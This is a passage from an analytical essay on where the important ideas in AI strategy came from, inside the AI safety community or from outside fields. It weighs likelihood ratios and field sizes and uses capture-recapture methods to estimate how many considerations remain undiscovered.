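| 6 | 0.24 | 19% |

Reclassifying one idea from outside to inside divides the ratio by 3.5. Someone who counted eight outside ideas would lean towards narrow attention, but would lean towards maturity after reclassifying two of them as inside ideas.

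The actual count by network is 13, so reversing the verdict would take more than two changes. But seven of the codes are open to challenge. A different wording of the claim would change the codes for gradual loss of control, lost influence, coups and values to inside, and the code for chips to mixed. The codes for explosive growth and copied minds would also change to inside if the Extropians were the community's first members.

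Accepting every challenge reduces the count to 6.5 and the ratio to about 0.44, which slightly favours maturity. It would be strange to accept all of them, and some corrections could go the other way, for example if a biologist turned out to have described learned goals in AI before Yudkowsky did. Still, a careful historian could make any of these choices. Counting first full arguments instead of first statements gives 7.5 and a ratio of about 1.6, which is hardly evidence.

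The ratio of 1,500 is not believable even if every idea is coded correctly. It depends on the figures of 60 and 30 per cent, which are guesses that ignore how the ideas were chosen. If most of the subjects belong to outside fields, the share of outside ideas should be high under either explanation. If the figures are instead 80 per cent for narrow attention and 75 per cent for maturity, thirteen outside ideas give a ratio of only 1.2.

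The formula also treats the sixteen ideas as independent evidence, but Hanson was the first to state two of them, in closely related work, and several others come from the same few years of debate. If the sixteen ideas contain only as much information as eight independent ones, the ratio falls from 1,500 to its square root, about 39.

### Other reasons for a high share

Outside fields could supply a large share of new ideas simply because they have more people. AI safety organisations employed very roughly 1,100 people in 2025, about half of them on technical research. IDEAS, an online index of economics research, lists 68,631 registered authors, or about 62 for every person at those organisations. The United States had 6,500 jobs for political scientists in 2024, not counting university teachers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Political Scientists*. The number of people who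 work on safety at AI companies is smaller still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

A group can be far better than average at finding new considerations and still find only a small share of them. Economists were the first to state four of the sixteen ideas, or about one for every 17,000 registered authors. Insiders were the first to state three, counting mixed cases as half, or one for every 370 people in the AI safety community. The community was much smaller when it had those ideas, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

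The invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Increasing the number of outsiders from 10 to 30 raises the expected outside share to 60 per cent under maturity and 89 per cent under narrow attention. The likelihood ratio for thirteen outside ideas is then between 3 and 4.

The size of outside fields doesn't make their work less worth reading, however. Most economists have never tried to answer a question about AI strategy, so their low rate of discovery per person is weak evidence of what an economist would find if paid to work on such a question for a year.

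The community may also have sensibly left some subjects to others. A LessWrong post, *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, quotes an example by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's theory and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. The evidence slightly favours phlogiston until noon on 23 April, when an experiment by Lavoisier tips it slightly the other way. If each chemist works on whichever theory is more probable, they all switch almost at once. Chemistry would do better if some chemists worked on each theory, even though each chemist has a good reason to join the majority.

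The same reasoning can justify ignoring economics. Suppose each researcher has a 20 per cent chance of finding the one important argument in a subject. If ten economists are already looking, the chance that all of them miss it is about 11 per cent, so an eleventh researcher raises the chance that someone finds it by about 2 percentage points. In a subject where nobody is looking, the same researcher would raise it by 20 points. In the early years, hardly anyone outside the community worked on alignment, so insiders had good reason to concentrate on it.

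Philosophers disagree about whether a group benefits from having people who deliberately look where others don't. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Muldoon treat research as exploring an unknown landscape in which height stands for importance. In their simulations, scientists who avoided approaches that others had tried did much better than those who followed their colleagues. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) replied in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work has any benefit for knowledge. So there is no general result on how widely a community should spread its attention.

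Dividing the work makes sense only if people read each other's results. If insiders left growth to economists and coups to political scientists, they should have picked up the important findings within a few years. A median lag of about ten years doesn't fit that explanation well. Where the idea of structural risk caught on, it reached the community quickly because FHI had hired a political scientist, but relying on one hire is less dependable than regularly reading work from other fields.

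Insiders also decide which considerations count as crucial. If they recognise only arguments that resemble their own, some outside ideas will go uncounted and the measured outside share will be too low. One check is to count only the eleven ideas that the community has fully adopted, since these are the ones it has found worth using. Eight of them came from outside and one is mixed, which gives an outside share of 77 per cent if the mixed idea counts as half.

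But of the ten candidates that insiders suggested to Daniel in private, only two clearly match any of the sixteen ideas. One was "internal optimizers", a term for goals that a system learns in training. The other was the importance of failures to bargain or coordinate, which Daniel thought was already present in *Racing to the Precipice*. These are the only two of the sixteen ideas that insiders stated first. A third candidate, the balance between attack and defence, overlaps with part of structural risk, which is a mixed case. The rest included acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other) and surrogate goals, in which an AI system adopts an extra goal so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of something people value.

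Both lists leave out ideas that at least one person found important. In December 2021 a forum user, Linch, posted in Daniel's thread about a 2015 paper in which Evan Williams argues that our society is almost certainly committing some great moral wrong without knowing it. Williams's reasons are that every past society that thought itself just did things we now condemn, and that there are too many possible errors to guard against them all, partly because avoiding one may mean committing another. Linch said the paper had made him less confident in hedging, which means acting in ways that do reasonably well under several moral theories. He also suspected that philosophers had made these points before 2015. If Williams was an outsider and was the first to make them, adding his paper would raise the outside share slightly.

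Recruitment could also affect the count, because outsiders who join the community become insiders. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* describes a model in which scientists have fixed skills and look for problems that suit those skills, rather than choosing a method to suit a problem. This helps explain why people move between fields. An economist who knows how to model growth may move into AI because it offers an unusually interesting growth problem.

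Such moves raise the share of outside ideas by discipline but explain much less of the share by network. The two totals differ by only one, because just two ideas are outside by discipline and mixed by network. Hanson moved closer to the community later, and coding him as mixed from the start would reduce the network total from 13 to 12.

Recruitment probably affects the share for full arguments more than the share for first statements, because anything recruits write after they join counts as inside. Hiring, rather than insiders' talent for developing other people's ideas, may therefore explain some of the gap between the 81 per cent share for first statements and the 47 per cent share for full arguments.

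### How many ideas has nobody found?

The maturity and narrow-attention explanations differ mainly in how many ideas they imply remain undiscovered, so estimating that number directly would be more useful than any argument based on where ideas came from. Biologists estimate how many fish they can't see by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and catching another batch later. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. The Danish biologist Petersen devised this method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, according to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. Health researchers use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*.

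Two groups searching for ideas can take the place of the two catches. If the groups find n₁ and n₂ ideas, and m of the ideas are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose insiders have found 12 ideas and outsiders 10, with 6 ideas on both lists. Each group must have found its ideas independently, but it doesn't matter here which group was first. Outsiders found 6 of the insiders' 12 ideas, or half. If they also found half of all the ideas, their 10 implies a total of 20. The two groups have found 16 between them (12 + 10 − 6), so 4 are still undiscovered. These numbers are invented too, because nobody has compiled two independent lists.

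Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) used this approach on beliefs about cause and effect in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*. They compared three collections of statements such as "virus causes sickness" and estimated from their overlap that people recognise about 293,000 causes and effects, of which the collections contained less than 6 per cent. They had more than 19,000 terms, while an estimate for AI strategy would have to rest on a few dozen ideas at most.

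Small numbers make the estimate very imprecise. When two medical reviewers searched the same set of papers, one found 177 relevant articles and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimate that both reviewers missed about 4 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For two lists of 12 and 10 ideas with 6 in common, their formula gives 5.8 missing ideas instead of the simpler estimate of 4, with a standard deviation of 5.3. An older correction for small samples gives 3.4. The same three numbers could come from a field with no ideas left to find or from one with ten.

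Deciding when two ideas are the same is also hard. Berenberg and Bagrow used a computer program that treated two descriptions as one when it scored their meanings as similar enough. In AI strategy, a person has to make that judgement. If we decide that accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are different ideas, for instance, the number of matches falls from 6 to 5, the estimated total rises to 24, and the estimated number undiscovered rises from 4 to 7.

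The formula gives an even worse result for two real lists, the sixteen ideas and Daniel's ten candidates. With two matches, it estimates a total of 80 ideas, of which 56 are missing from both lists. That figure is unreliable because the lists have different purposes. Daniel wanted ideas from after 2015, and some of his candidates were not about AI at all, so an idea that suited one list was often unsuitable for the other. This makes matches rarer and the estimate too high.

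If insiders and outsiders were searching for the same kind of idea, the estimate would probably be wrong in the opposite direction. The formula assumes that the two groups find ideas independently, but they read some of the same books and newspapers. Kasirzadeh started partly from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, for example, and so did Kulveit's group. Shared reading leads people to the same ideas, which makes m too large. Because the formula divides by m, N is then too small, and the field looks closer to complete than it is.

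*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how large this bias can be. The US government had two lists of people killed by police over eight years. It assumed the lists were independent and estimated 7,427 deaths, of which 2,103 were on neither list. But 26 states had compiled one of the lists entirely from media reports, and a death that attracted reporters was also more likely to appear on the other list. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between similar lists in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. Allowing for the same dependence in the United States raised the estimate to about 10,000 deaths and more than doubled the number on neither list.

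The correction is simple for the invented example. An odds ratio shows how much one group's discovery of an idea raises the odds that the other group has found it too. If there is no dependence it is 1, and otherwise

undiscovered ideas = odds ratio × (found only by insiders × found only by outsiders) / found by both

With counts of 6, 4 and 6, the estimated number of undiscovered ideas is 4 times the odds ratio. The increase in the estimate of police killings corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, which would mean between 9 and 10 undiscovered ideas. An odds ratio of 3 would mean 12, so the two groups would have found only 16 of 28 ideas.

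Two lists alone are not enough to measure the odds ratio, but a third makes it possible. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Policy practitioners could supply a third list for AI strategy. They would have to write it without consulting the other two, which might be difficult now that so many of them know people in AI safety.

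The method also assumes that the total number of considerations stays the same while people search for them. Control over chips became an important consideration only after AI research came to depend on huge numbers of chips. If technology keeps creating new considerations, as MacAskill expects, an estimate of the total will soon be out of date.

Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most badly when some items are much harder to find than the rest. Both groups may then miss nearly all the hard items and wrongly conclude that they have found almost everything. In AI strategy, the hardest considerations to find are probably those that, like Omohundro's, require knowledge from two fields. Each group working alone would leave such ideas off its list.
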